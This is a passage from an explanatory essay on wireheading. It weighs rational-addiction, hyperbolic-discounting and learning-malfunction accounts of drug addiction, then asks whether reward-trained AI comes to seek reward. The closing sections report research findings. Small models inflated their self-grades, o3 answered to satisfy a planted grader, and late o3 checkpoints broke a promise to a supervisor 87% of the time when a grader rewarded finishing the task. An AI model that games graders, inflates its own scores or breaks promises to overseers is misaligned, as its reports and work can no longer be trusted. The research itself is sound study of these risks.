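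## Is compulsive wireheading optimisation or a malfunction of learning?

The woman who gave herself a sore finger by turning up her electrode may have been doing what was best by her own impatient standard, or her brain may have learned to value the current far more than it was worth. Few people have had such an electrode, so most of the evidence comes from drug addiction. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, writes that people first blamed addiction on a lack of will and later called it a disease, and that it is still hard to define. But economists, psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed explanations precise enough to test.

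### A consistent plan to stay addicted

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions usually come from planning ahead with stable preferences. Their agent keeps a stock of past use, which grows with each dose and wears off over time. The stock makes any given dose less satisfying, which is tolerance. It also makes taking a dose more valuable compared with going without, which is reinforcement. Past use leads to more use when:

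(σ + 2w) × r > h

Here σ is the agent's rate of impatience, w is how fast the stock wears off, r is how much past use raises the value of an extra dose, and h is how quickly the harm accelerates as the stock builds up. A higher σ makes the condition easier to meet, so impatient people are more likely to become addicted to harmful things. But if r is large enough, even an agent with σ = 0 can meet it.

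A simpler example with invented numbers shows how the choice works. Suppose a drug gives an agent these amounts of pleasure in a year:

| | Takes the drug | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained last year | 8 | 5 |
| Took it last year | 4 | 0 |

Taking the drug every year is worth 8 + 4γ/(1 − γ), and never taking it is worth 5/(1 − γ). The agent therefore starts if its discount factor γ is below 0.75. Once it is addicted, continuing is worth 4/(1 − γ), and quitting for good is worth 5γ/(1 − γ), so it continues if γ is below 0.8.

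An agent with γ = 0.7 starts wireheading, never stops, and never regrets its plan. An agent with γ = 0.9 never starts, and would quit at once if someone else got it addicted. At γ = 0.78, the agent wouldn't start, but it wouldn't quit if it were already addicted. Becker and Murphy use a similar effect to explain how a temporary event, such as peer pressure in adolescence or the stress of fighting in Vietnam, can leave a rational person permanently addicted. Most of the soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam gave up drugs after coming home, but many did not.

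Critics object that the theory implies that addicts are happy, whereas real ones are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier if someone stopped them. The addict in the example gets 4 units a year. It would get 5 if it had never started, but 0 in its first year without the drug. So an addict who gets little pleasure from a drug may still be maximising pleasure.

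One way to test the theory is to look at how people respond when they expect a price to rise. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.7 hasn't started yet and learns that a price rise next year will reduce its pleasure from each year's use by one unit from then on. Before the news, starting was worth 17.3 units and abstaining 16.7. After the news, starting is worth only 16.2, even if the agent makes the best choice available and quits next year. It therefore abstains today, although today's price hasn't changed. An agent that ignored the future would compare 8 units from using today with 5 from abstaining, and take the drug.

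### Is milk addictive?

Early tests supported Becker and Murphy. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) used interviews with American adults to compare their theory with the alternatives that smoking isn't addictive or that smokers ignore the future, and the results favoured rational addiction. Researchers usually tested whether next year's consumption helps predict this year's, after accounting for last year's consumption and prices. If it does, people seem to be planning ahead.

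But when Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied this test to Canadian data in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, milk, eggs and oranges all looked rationally addictive, milk even more so than cigarettes. People buy about as much milk one year as the next, whether or not they plan ahead. In their simulations, the test gave false results whenever consumption changed slowly, or when even a small part of the change in prices was a response to demand.

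Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, went back to the same Canadian data with a different test. They replaced next year's consumption with next year's price, which comes closer to what the theory is about. In simulations with consumers who had habits but no foresight, their method correctly found no foresight. The real data gave these results:

| Good | Effect of next year's price on this year's use | Standard error |
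|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.136 | 0.120 |

Only the effect for cigarettes is clearly different from zero, and it is negative, as Becker and Murphy predicted. The data are yearly totals for one country, so they can't show which smokers looked ahead.

Smokers also respond to news about the health risks of smoking. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964. Among men aged 21 to 24, smoking rates fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although most of the harm they were avoiding was decades away. This is strong evidence that many smokers take the future into account, but weaker evidence that those who read the same news and kept smoking do so too.

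### Always quitting next year

A person can look ahead and still fail to follow a plan. Suppose that the agent in the example is already addicted and has γ = 0.9, but also multiplies everything after the current year by 0.7. Economists often use this extra step as a simple substitute for hyperbolic discounting. Quitting costs the agent 4 units in the year it quits and gains it 1 unit in every later year:

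- quitting now: −4 + 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = −4 + 6.3 = 2.3
- quitting next year: 0.7 × (−0.9 × 4 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.7 × 4.5 = 3.15

Quitting now and quitting next year are both better than never quitting, but quitting next year is better than quitting now. A naive agent reaches the same conclusion every year, so it never quits. Without the extra factor of 0.7, it would quit at once. Each delay would be the best choice by the agent's standard at the time if the agent then quit the next year, as it wrongly expects to.

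Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi (2001) built this kind of inconsistency into Becker and Murphy's theory. They also found that American smokers cut down after their state passed a tax increase but before it took effect. This confirms that smokers look ahead, but both consistent and inconsistent smokers do that. As Dragone and Raggi point out, the two versions of the theory lead to equations of the same form, so data on prices and consumption can't sharply distinguish them. Their policy implications are very different, because a tax can help an inconsistent smoker do what she had already planned but only makes a consistent smoker pay more.

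A better test is whether people will risk money to restrict themselves. A consistent addict has no reason to, because she already expects to do what she now thinks best. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a urine test for nicotine six months later. About 11% signed up, and smokers who were offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't offered it. Most smokers turned it down, perhaps because they were consistent, didn't want to quit, or wrongly believed they could quit without it.

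The psychiatrist George Ainslie has long explained addiction by hyperbolic discounting. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, Ainslie (2024) goes further and claims that the same reward process drives addictions and adaptive choices, which differ only in their time course. In his view, a drug has "hijacked" someone only if she prefers it temporarily, for instance when it is close, and not before or afterwards. If she wanted it steadily, it would be a goal like any other, even if it left her with fewer descendants, as birth control also does while making people better off.

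By this standard, a hedonist that plans to use an electrode, uses it and is glad afterwards isn't addicted, no matter how often it presses the button. That seems right if the pleasure is real.

Ainslie allows that unforeseen bursts of appetite, as well as hyperbolic discounting, can cause temporary preferences. He cites Gary Badger and colleagues (2007), who asked 13 people in treatment for heroin addiction how much money an extra dose of their medication, buprenorphine, would be worth to them. The patients valued it more just before their regular dose, when they were craving it, than just after, even if they would not receive the extra dose for five days. Their craving when asked should have made no difference to what a dose was worth five days later. This looks like a forecasting error, which a hedonist would want to correct, rather than impatience.

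### A learning signal that never stops

If addiction is a malfunction of learning, addictions differ from other choices in more than their time course. An addict may come to value a drug more than any pleasure it has given her would justify.

Reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner gets and the reward it expected. If a situation turns out better than expected, the error is positive and the learner raises its estimate of the situation's value. *Nonhuman gamblers* describes how researchers in the mid-1990s realised that dopamine follows a similar pattern. When a monkey gets an unexpected sip of juice, its dopamine neurons fire. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, the neurons fire at the light and no longer respond to the juice, because it is now expected.

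Leaving out discounting, the learning rule is:

error = reward + value of what comes next − value expected

new value = old value + α × error

The learning rate α determines how much the learner changes its estimate each time. As the estimate approaches the true value, the error shrinks to zero and learning stops.

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, supposes that an addictive drug also raises dopamine directly, by an amount D that no amount of learning can cancel. For a drug, the error becomes:

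error = max(reward + value of what comes next − value expected, 0) + D

The error is at least D no matter how highly the learner already values the drug. Each use therefore raises the drug's learned value by at least αD, so that value grows without limit.

Suppose α = 0.1 and the drug gives a reward of 1. Without the surge, the drug's learned value would climb towards 1 and level off. With D = 0.025, the figure Redish used in a simulation, the learned value passes 1 after 36 uses, reaches 2 after about 436 and is about 3.4 after 1,000. If the learner is also offered a natural reward worth 2, it prefers that at first but will choose the drug more and more often, even though the drug still gives a reward of only 1. Redish calls this inherently irrational, because the learner eventually turns down a larger reward for a smaller one.

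Redish stresses that the prediction error isn't pleasure, and he thinks learned value is closer to wanting than to liking. Agents that act on the learned value fall into the trap, but a hedonist with this learning system could still avoid it by keeping a record of how each dose felt and deciding by that.

Redish thinks the value is highly unlikely to grow without limit, since the brain would probably compensate. He therefore also tried a version in which each dose makes all rewards and surges 1% less effective. All values then stay finite, but the addiction remains. In the example, the drug's learned value would level off at about 1. The natural reward would start at 2 but fall below the drug's learned value after about 80 doses, because each dose weakens natural rewards too. This may be closer to how addicts describe their lives, with little pleasure in anything and the drug still their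 first choice.

#### Blocking

The sharpest test of Redish's idea concerns blocking, an effect in animal learning. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the food, leaving no prediction error to learn from. But if a drug always produces a prediction error, as Redish proposes, a rat should learn about the light even when the tone already predicts the drug.

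Leigh Panlilio and colleagues (2007) tested this with cocaine and found that blocking occurred, just as it does with food. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argue that cocaine was a poor choice of drug. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine and tends to inhibit the neurons that release it, whereas nicotine increases the short bursts of firing that are supposed to carry the error. This defence may be correct, but Redish built his model on assumptions about cocaine. If cocaine doesn't produce a false error, the model doesn't explain why people become addicted to it.

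Jaffe and colleagues ran their own test on 134 rats, using nicotine or food. Some rats first spent ten days learning that one cue predicted the reward, while for others that cue came at unrelated times. All of them then spent four days with a second cue that did predict the reward. Finally, the rats could press a lever to turn on the second cue, and the researchers measured what share of all their presses were on that lever rather than on one that did nothing:

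| Reward | First cue predicted it | First cue didn't predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 59% | 69% |
| Nicotine | 57% | 55% |

The first cue blocked learning about the second for food but apparently not for nicotine, though the difference between the two rewards was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). A bigger problem is that the nicotine rats in the right-hand column did no better than chance, even though nothing should have blocked their learning about the second cue. If they learned nothing about it, the experiment can't show whether blocking would have prevented that learning.

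The better evidence comes from the seven nicotine rats that had responded most to the first cue. They pressed for the second cue 74% of the time, which suggests that they had learned about it. But they had pressed for the first cue 91% of the time, and with only seven rats, blocking could easily explain a fall of that size. So the prediction has failed for cocaine and has only weak support for nicotine.

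*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) revises Redish's model to fit the cocaine result. It adds a threshold that rises with long drug use, so that a reward has to be larger to count as better than expected. The revised model predicts that blocking occurs with cocaine and that long use makes an agent more impulsive about other rewards. It keeps the idea that drugs distort learning but drops the claim that the prediction error never stops.

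#### Other tests

Another of Redish's predictions has more support. If a drug raises dopamine directly, dopamine should rise both at the cue and when the drug arrives, even in an experienced user. Paul Phillips and colleagues found this double signal in rats that had learned to associate a sound and a light with cocaine. According to *Disordered gambling*, tests in people have given less clear results. The review also objects more generally that a dopamine surge that learning can't cancel doesn't fully explain addiction, because gamblers can become addicted without taking anything that raises dopamine directly, and similar learning seems to take place in them.

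Electrical brain stimulation fits Redish's model better than gambling does, because it can drive dopamine neurons no matter how well the animal predicts it. But rats that can stimulate themselves for an hour a day press at a steady rate for months. If the learned value kept growing, one might expect them to press faster, unless they were already pressing as fast as they could or as often as they wanted.

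Redish also predicts that people become less sensitive to a drug's price the longer they use it. In his simulation, raising the cost of each choice by 0.1 reduced drug choices by about 8% and choices of a natural reward by about 15%. Becker and Murphy, by contrast, predict that a lasting price rise has a larger long-run effect on more addictive goods. Dragone and Raggi estimate that a lasting 10% rise in cigarette prices cuts smoking by about 2.3% at first and 5.9% eventually. But any persistent habit would produce a response that grows over time.

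Becker and Murphy also cite evidence that even small increases in state liquor taxes greatly reduce deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes. This counts against Redish if deaths fall because heavy drinkers cut down, but not if they fall only because fewer people become heavy drinkers. Settling the matter would require following the same drinkers for years to see whether each becomes less sensitive to price.

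Some addicts take a drug they say they don't value, and this is the observation that best fits a learning malfunction. Keramati and Gutkin (2012), in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, call it a "self-described mistake". In their model, the brain makes decisions at several levels, from abstract plans down to habitual actions, and passes the learning signal from each level to the one below. Long-term drug use distorts that signal, so habits come to favour the drug strongly even though it has a low value at the top level, where the addict thinks about what she wants. She can therefore honestly say she doesn't want the drug and still take it.

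Impatience doesn't explain this, because even a very impatient person should value the drug highly at the moment she takes it. The heroin addicts who worked for doses of morphine they rated at zero are a possible example. But a rating of how much someone likes a dose may leave out relief from withdrawal, which would give a hedonist a good reason to take it.

### Carrying out adaptations

An evolutionary explanation of compulsive wireheading starts from the idea that organisms carry out adaptations rather than calculate how to leave the most descendants. Adaptations are habits and drives that evolved because they helped the organisms' ancestors reproduce. For example, a taste for sugar and fat led hunter-gatherers to scarce and valuable foods, and now it leads people to chocolate bars. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes this argument in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*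 (2007), using a phrase from the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides.

Tomasik applies the same phrase to humans. He regards drugs as an accident that evolution had little reason to prevent, because most animals don't know how to fake their own reward signals. If a drug were common enough, natural selection would eventually favour animals that found it less rewarding. He adds that an animal that learns from reward needs something like boredom, or it may keep exploiting one source of reward until it dies of thirst. An electrode that acts after the brain has adjusted rewards for hunger and fullness may bypass that protection.

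If this explanation is right, populations long exposed to a drug should be less attracted to it. Ainslie mentions a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations, and suggests that evolution may be slowly correcting the problem. The gene fits the prediction, but it could also have spread for another reason.

In *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, Smith and Tasnádi (2005) connect evolution with Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction. They work out when it is biologically optimal to form a habit, so that past consumption raises present consumption, and argue that the brain's response to opiates has many of the features that theories of this kind assume. On their view, harmful addiction occurs when a mechanism for forming useful habits fails to find the best course. For example, an animal that finds a rich new food may benefit from eating more of it each day, but the same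 tendency would harm it if it found heroin.

None of this shows that addicts fail to maximise pleasure. An "adaptation-executer" is contrasted with an agent that maximises fitness, and a drive to maximise one's own pleasure could itself be an adaptation. Showing a malfunction that matters to a hedonist requires finding an adaptation that keeps operating after it has stopped producing pleasure.

### Are addicts unusually impatient?

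Becker and Murphy's theory and Ainslie's both predict that addicts discount the future steeply, and on average they do. Gregory Madden and colleagues (1997) asked people with opioid addictions to choose between smaller amounts of money now and larger amounts later. These participants discounted money more steeply than people who didn't use drugs, and discounted heroin more steeply than money. Warren Bickel and colleagues (1999) found that smokers discounted money more steeply than people who had never smoked, while ex-smokers were much like those who had never smoked.

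The result for ex-smokers could mean that smoking makes people impatient and quitting reverses this, or that patient smokers are more likely to quit. Janet Audrain-McGovern and colleagues (2009) followed nearly 1,000 teenagers into early adulthood to see whether impatience or smoking came first. Those who discounted more steeply were slightly more likely to take up smoking, and taking it up didn't seem to make them more impatient. Similarly, Jennifer Perry and colleagues (2005) found that impulsive rats learned to give themselves cocaine faster than patient ones.

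So some of the impatience comes before the addiction. Drugs may add to it, as the revised version of Redish's model predicts, but nicotine is a poor drug for ruling that out because its users can lead fairly ordinary lives. Heroin or alcohol might increase impatience more. An addict who expects to die young, or who doubts that the researcher will pay in a month, also has a reason other than pure time preference to take the money now.

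The differences are also too small to explain addiction on their own. Many impatient people never become addicted, and the effect among the teenagers was weak. Impatience seems to be one risk factor among several.

#### Paying people to abstain

Addicts often respond to modest payments. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave 40 people with cocaine addictions the same counselling, but half of them also earned vouchers for goods whenever a urine test showed no cocaine. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% in the other group. The voucher group's longest period without cocaine averaged nearly 12 weeks, about twice the other group's average.

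This rules out the idea that addicts can't help taking the drug whatever the alternative. It is less useful for choosing between the explanations, because all of them are consistent with addicts responding to alternatives. A rational addict takes into account the voucher she would lose by using cocaine. Redish's learner compares the drug's learned value with the alternative, so it will choose a large enough voucher over the drug. Redish thinks this may explain both why vouchers work and why they don't work for everyone, and predicts that they work best early in an addiction.

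Vouchers work when much larger incentives have failed. Giving up cocaine might save someone's job, marriage and health, which are surely worth more than a voucher, but those benefits come slowly and the voucher comes soon. Jennifer Lussier and colleagues (2006) combined the results of 30 studies and found that vouchers had a larger effect when people received them at once. An addict who discounted exponentially, and so had consistent preferences over time, would have to be extraordinarily impatient for a delay of a few days to matter much, and at that rate she would care almost nothing about next year. A hyperbolic discounter could care a lot about a short delay and still care a lot about next year. But immediate vouchers are also easier to learn from, so this result fits a learning explanation too.

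### Is impatience itself a malfunction?

An animal that seems to discount hyperbolically may be getting as much reward as it can. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, consider an agent that faces the same kind of choice again and again and wants the highest average rate of reward. Time it spends on one reward is time it can't spend on others. Suppose a reward R takes t seconds to get, and the agent then spends T seconds on other things, which bring no reward, before it can choose again. Its rate of reward is R/(T + t). An immediate reward of size v would give the same rate if v/T = R/(T + t), so the delayed reward is worth:

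v = R × T/(T + t) = R/(1 + t/T)

This is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1/T. Delay matters to the agent only because it affects how much reward the agent can get in the time. If the other activities also bring some reward, the agent loses that too while it waits.

Suppose a rat can have 4 units of food after 5 seconds or 6 units after 15, and the next choice comes 10 seconds after it eats. Always taking the smaller reward gives 4/15 = 0.27 units a second, and always waiting gives 6/25 = 0.24, so the rat should take the smaller one. If the experimenter adds 40 seconds to both delays, the rates are 4/55 = 0.073 and 6/65 = 0.092, so the rat should wait for the larger one. A rat that reverses its preference in this way gets the most food it can in both cases.

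Animals judge well whether to take or leave a single offer, but when choosing between two, they often take the smaller, sooner reward even if waiting would give a higher rate. Sutlief and colleagues suggest that they give too little weight to time outside the choice. For example, if 40 seconds pass between meals instead of 10, waiting yields 6/55 = 0.11 units a second, while taking the sooner reward yields 4/45 = 0.09. A rat that counted only a quarter of those 40 seconds would behave as if the gap were still 10 seconds and take the smaller reward.

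So the shape of an animal's discounting curve isn't evidence of a malfunction. But the argument holds only if the choices recur and the animal can't do anything else while it waits for a reward. Someone who chooses $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 can do other things in the meantime, and someone choosing between heroin and her health in 20 years won't make that choice a thousand times. A rule that works well for foraging could do great harm in choices like these. If people inherited their impatience from animals that foraged, it is an evolved adaptation that operates whether or not it still helps them.

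If a hedonist is impatient only because its brain treats every delay as lost foraging time, it is misapplying a rule of thumb, and better information could change its mind. A hedonist with a pure time preference isn't making this mistake, because it values pleasure less merely for coming later.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several observations that people cite for one explanation fit the others equally well. The following ones would help to separate them:

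| Observation | Rational addiction | Hyperbolic discounting | Learning malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use falls when the user expects a price rise | Yes | Yes | Not if use is a pure habit |
| The user pays to restrict her own later use | No | Yes, if she foresees giving in | Yes, if she foresees giving in |
| She takes the drug while judging, at that moment, that she'd be better off without it | No | No | Yes |
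| She learns about new cues for a drug that she already fully expects | No prediction | No prediction | Yes, on Redish's original model |

Smokers provide good evidence for the first row, and the Philippine contract shows that at least some of them fit the second. The third row would be the most informative, but it depends on what addicts report, and people who think they shouldn't want a drug may say that they don't.

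The explanations can all be partly true, even of the same person. An impatient teenager might start smoking because the pleasure seems worth it, as Becker and Murphy suppose. At 30 she might plan every month to quit the next. By 50 she might light a cigarette without noticing, and get only relief from a craving. Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008), in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, similarly treat addiction as a decision-making system performing badly, which it could do in more than one way. An evolutionary explanation is compatible with all of these, since it concerns why people have such a system.

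These explanations can't all be true of the same cigarette, because they differ on whether the smoker judges it to be the best choice at that moment and, if she does, whether she had planned to smoke it. Both questions could be answered much more precisely for an electrode than for a drug, because an electrode can record every press. The user would decide a week ahead how much to use it, decide again with the button in her hand, and rate her pleasure after each press. A hedonist carrying out a consistent plan would keep to her first decision and give high ratings, or at least expect to feel worse if she stopped. If she pressed more than she had planned but enjoyed it, hyperbolic discounting would be the likelier explanation. If she kept pressing while her ratings fell to zero and stopping caused her no discomfort, she would no longer be maximising pleasure at any discount rate.

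## Does training by reward produce AI systems that seek reward?

Nobody knows whether an AI system feels anything when it receives a reward in training, so a system that sought reward would not necessarily be a hedonist. But we can still ask, as we can about pleasure, whether a learner shaped by reward comes to seek reward itself or only the things that reward reinforced.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something and an automatic grader gives the result a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the program so that it does more of what scored well and less of what scored badly. AI companies train language models this way on tasks such as coding, where the reward may depend on whether the code passes tests.

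### Reward as a source of habits

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents trained by reward will probably not aim mainly at reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Turner accepts that an agent built to maximise reward would fit this definition and would wirehead, as Ring and Orseau's agent did with its delusion box, but doubts that training produces such agents.

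Turner's example is someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". None of these is about reward, so the person becomes keener on pizza and friends but not on reward itself. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that thought too. Turner thinks this could lead to wireheading, but that a person's values could also develop in other ways.

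Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot later works out that the button causes its training. Turner doubts that it would want to press the button, since nothing in its history has strengthened thoughts about doing so. The robot can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. That would be bad by its present goals, so it leaves the button alone, much as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent refuses to rewrite its utility function. Turner thinks this is why most people don't wirehead.

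Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that try to get it. Turner's example is evolution, which selected for animals that leave many descendants, yet people don't make this their aim. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then robots that seek reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well.

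Another objection comes from theorems showing that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent trained by such an algorithm would end up travelling there to take it. Turner answers that the theorems' conditions don't hold in practice. For example, an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself.

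These replies show that selection for reward doesn't guarantee an agent that wants reward, but not that such an agent is unlikely. The case for its being unlikely depends on what the agent thinks about during training. A robot that has only dealt with rubbish may have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but a language model has read a lot about rewards, tests and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner mentions that starting from such a model changes the situation in ways the essay doesn't analyse.

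### A planner whose desires keep changing

Turner's argument mainly concerns agents that learn what to do without necessarily planning. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, reaches a similar conclusion about agents that do plan, a group in which he includes people. His account goes like this:

1. A planner has a model of the world but no desires to begin with. It always chooses the plan it finds most desirable.
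2. A separate learning process, which Byrnes calls a demon, edits the planner's desires to match the rewards it gets. If the planner gave an event 10 points of desire and the reward turned out to be −5, the demon makes such events less desirable.
3. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it follows rules of thumb. For instance, it may credit whatever the planner was thinking about when an unexpected reward arrived.
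4. The planner therefore comes to want many different things, such as food and friendship.
5. If the planner learns that it has a reward signal, it may sometimes be thinking about the signal when an unexpected reward arrives. The demon can then make the signal itself desirable.

The planner and the demon together tend towards more reward, but the planner, which makes the plans, wants whatever the demon has taught it to want. It might want reward itself, and Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which makes an agent prefer more reward if everything else is equal, from a strong one, which makes it care only about reward. He suspects that nearly all people have the weak drive and hardly any have the strong one, though he isn't sure that wanting to feel good is the same as wanting the brain's reward signal.

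The strong drive is rare, in his view, partly because earlier desires get in the way. The demon acts only on reward prediction errors, so it has nothing to do once the planner expects the right reward. Suppose a child has learned that sweets bring a reward of 1. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain accompany the same reward. If the desirability of the signals starts at 0, then the next time she eats a sweet while thinking about her brain, the error is:

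reward − (desirability of sweets + desirability of signals) = 1 − (1 + 0) = 0

The demon changes nothing, so she still wants sweets and doesn't want the signals. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers", and it is the same blocking effect researchers have found in rats. Timing may also protect her. If the demon credits whatever came just before the surprise, the reward signal arrives too late to get much credit.

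This protection should fail when the earlier desire predicts the reward badly. Suppose a model has learned to value good code at 1, and a faulty grader then gives a reward of 1 to bad code that happens to pass its tests. The model predicted 0, so the prediction error is 1, and training can raise the value of a thought like "this will satisfy the grader". If that value starts at 0 and each such episode moves it a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, it will be about 0.65 after ten episodes. So if Byrnes is right, graders that can be fooled should be particularly likely to produce models that aim to satisfy graders. His account is only a rough guide here, because he describes a program with separate parts for planning and for desires, whereas a language model is usually a single network.

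### The case for reward as a simple goal

Alex Mallen makes the opposing argument in *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Seeking reward is a single goal that works in every part of training, and training may favour widely useful patterns of thought because it reinforces them more often. Suppose a model trains on 20 kinds of task, with 1,000 episodes of each. A habit that helps with only one kind of task can be reinforced at most 1,000 times, but the thought "work out what gets rewarded and do it" could be reinforced 20,000 times.

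Turner accepts that a broad range of tasks might have this effect but points out that training selects equally strongly for agents that simply do the tasks. "Do what the user wants" is also a single goal that applies everywhere, and a model that follows it earns as much as a reward-seeker if graders always reward what users want, but less if they don't. How strongly training favours reward-seeking may therefore depend on how often graders are wrong and whether the model detects their errors.

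Mallen also compares the reward-seeker with a schemer, an AI that pursues reward only because doing so helps it achieve some long-term aim. The schemer has to remember why it is pursuing reward and be ready to stop if the plan no longer serves its aim. It never needs that reasoning during training, so it may lose that reasoning and become a plain reward-seeker.

However, the same argument supports other simple goals. A model might aim to have each of its actions reinforced, or to be the model the company deploys, whether or not this brings it reward. Mallen calls all of these models fitness-seekers, because their goals are close to whatever makes their behaviour survive training. Mallen thinks it far from certain that training will produce any of them and expects real models to have a mixture of motives.

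### Models that mark their own work

Africa and Ting tested what happens when a model controls its own reward. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in a sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Model grades its own answer | Source of the reward |
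|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

In the Selfgrade condition, Llama graded its summaries at about 0.95 out of 1, but they scored only about 0.05 on an external measure of how much their wording overlaps with a reference summary. In the Control condition, its summaries scored about 0.20. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since Llama's grades were still about 0.55 too high in the Honest condition, where a high grade earned it no reward. When the grade was its reward, they were about 0.92 too high, so control over the reward seems to account for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. The effect was smaller when there was a clear right answer, with grades for film reviews about 0.20 too high.

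This is a simple form of wireheading, and it happened with very little training. But it doesn't show that the models wanted reward. The training algorithm strengthened whatever the model had just done whenever the grade was high, and a habit of writing high grades would produce the same figures. The fall in Llama's score doesn't show that it chose to neglect its summaries either, because nothing in the Selfgrade condition rewarded good summaries. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

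A model that seeks reward would change its behaviour as soon as it had convincing evidence that something different was now rewarded, while a model that had only formed a habit would carry on as before, at least until further training changed the habit.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had seen models write about their graders while reasoning. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4 to satisfy the grader.

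What a model writes is an unreliable measure of why it acts. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model mentioned graders in 30–32% of their reasoning but aimed their final actions at the grader in 39–42% of cases. Telling the model what the grader wants and watching its response doesn't work well either, because the model may not believe the statement or may realise it is being tested.

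Højmark and colleagues instead trained the new belief into the model. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, in which the grader preferred one way of writing code. The documents described the grader's preferences but not how AI models behaved, so the model couldn't copy behaviour from them.

Even then, a change in behaviour would be ambiguous. If a model reads that graders like double quotation marks and starts using them, it may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore set the grader against someone else. They made two copies of the model. One learned that the grader preferred a certain feature and that users preferred the opposite, while the other learned the reverse. The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the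 grader gap as the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader wants it and users don't) − (rate of the feature when users want it and the grader doesn't)

For example, if the first copy uses double quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap.

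Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two of the versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it means the method's zero point is uncertain, so changes in the gap are more informative than its size.

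#### The gap during o3's training

The main experiment used four versions of o3 saved at successive points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these are not the versions OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version, one for every combination of three features of coding style, six pairs of parties and both directions of preference. The pairs were drawn from four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The researchers tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

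They averaged the gaps in log-odds, where a rate p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), to avoid understating changes near 0% or 100%. On this scale, rises from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% each count as about one unit. The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions, whichever party the grader was up against. The gap changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership. This suggests that the later versions had not simply absorbed the documents better, since one would expect that to widen the other gaps as well.

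The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, though the models may have recalled the documents less often on some tasks.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't finish the job without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

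| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

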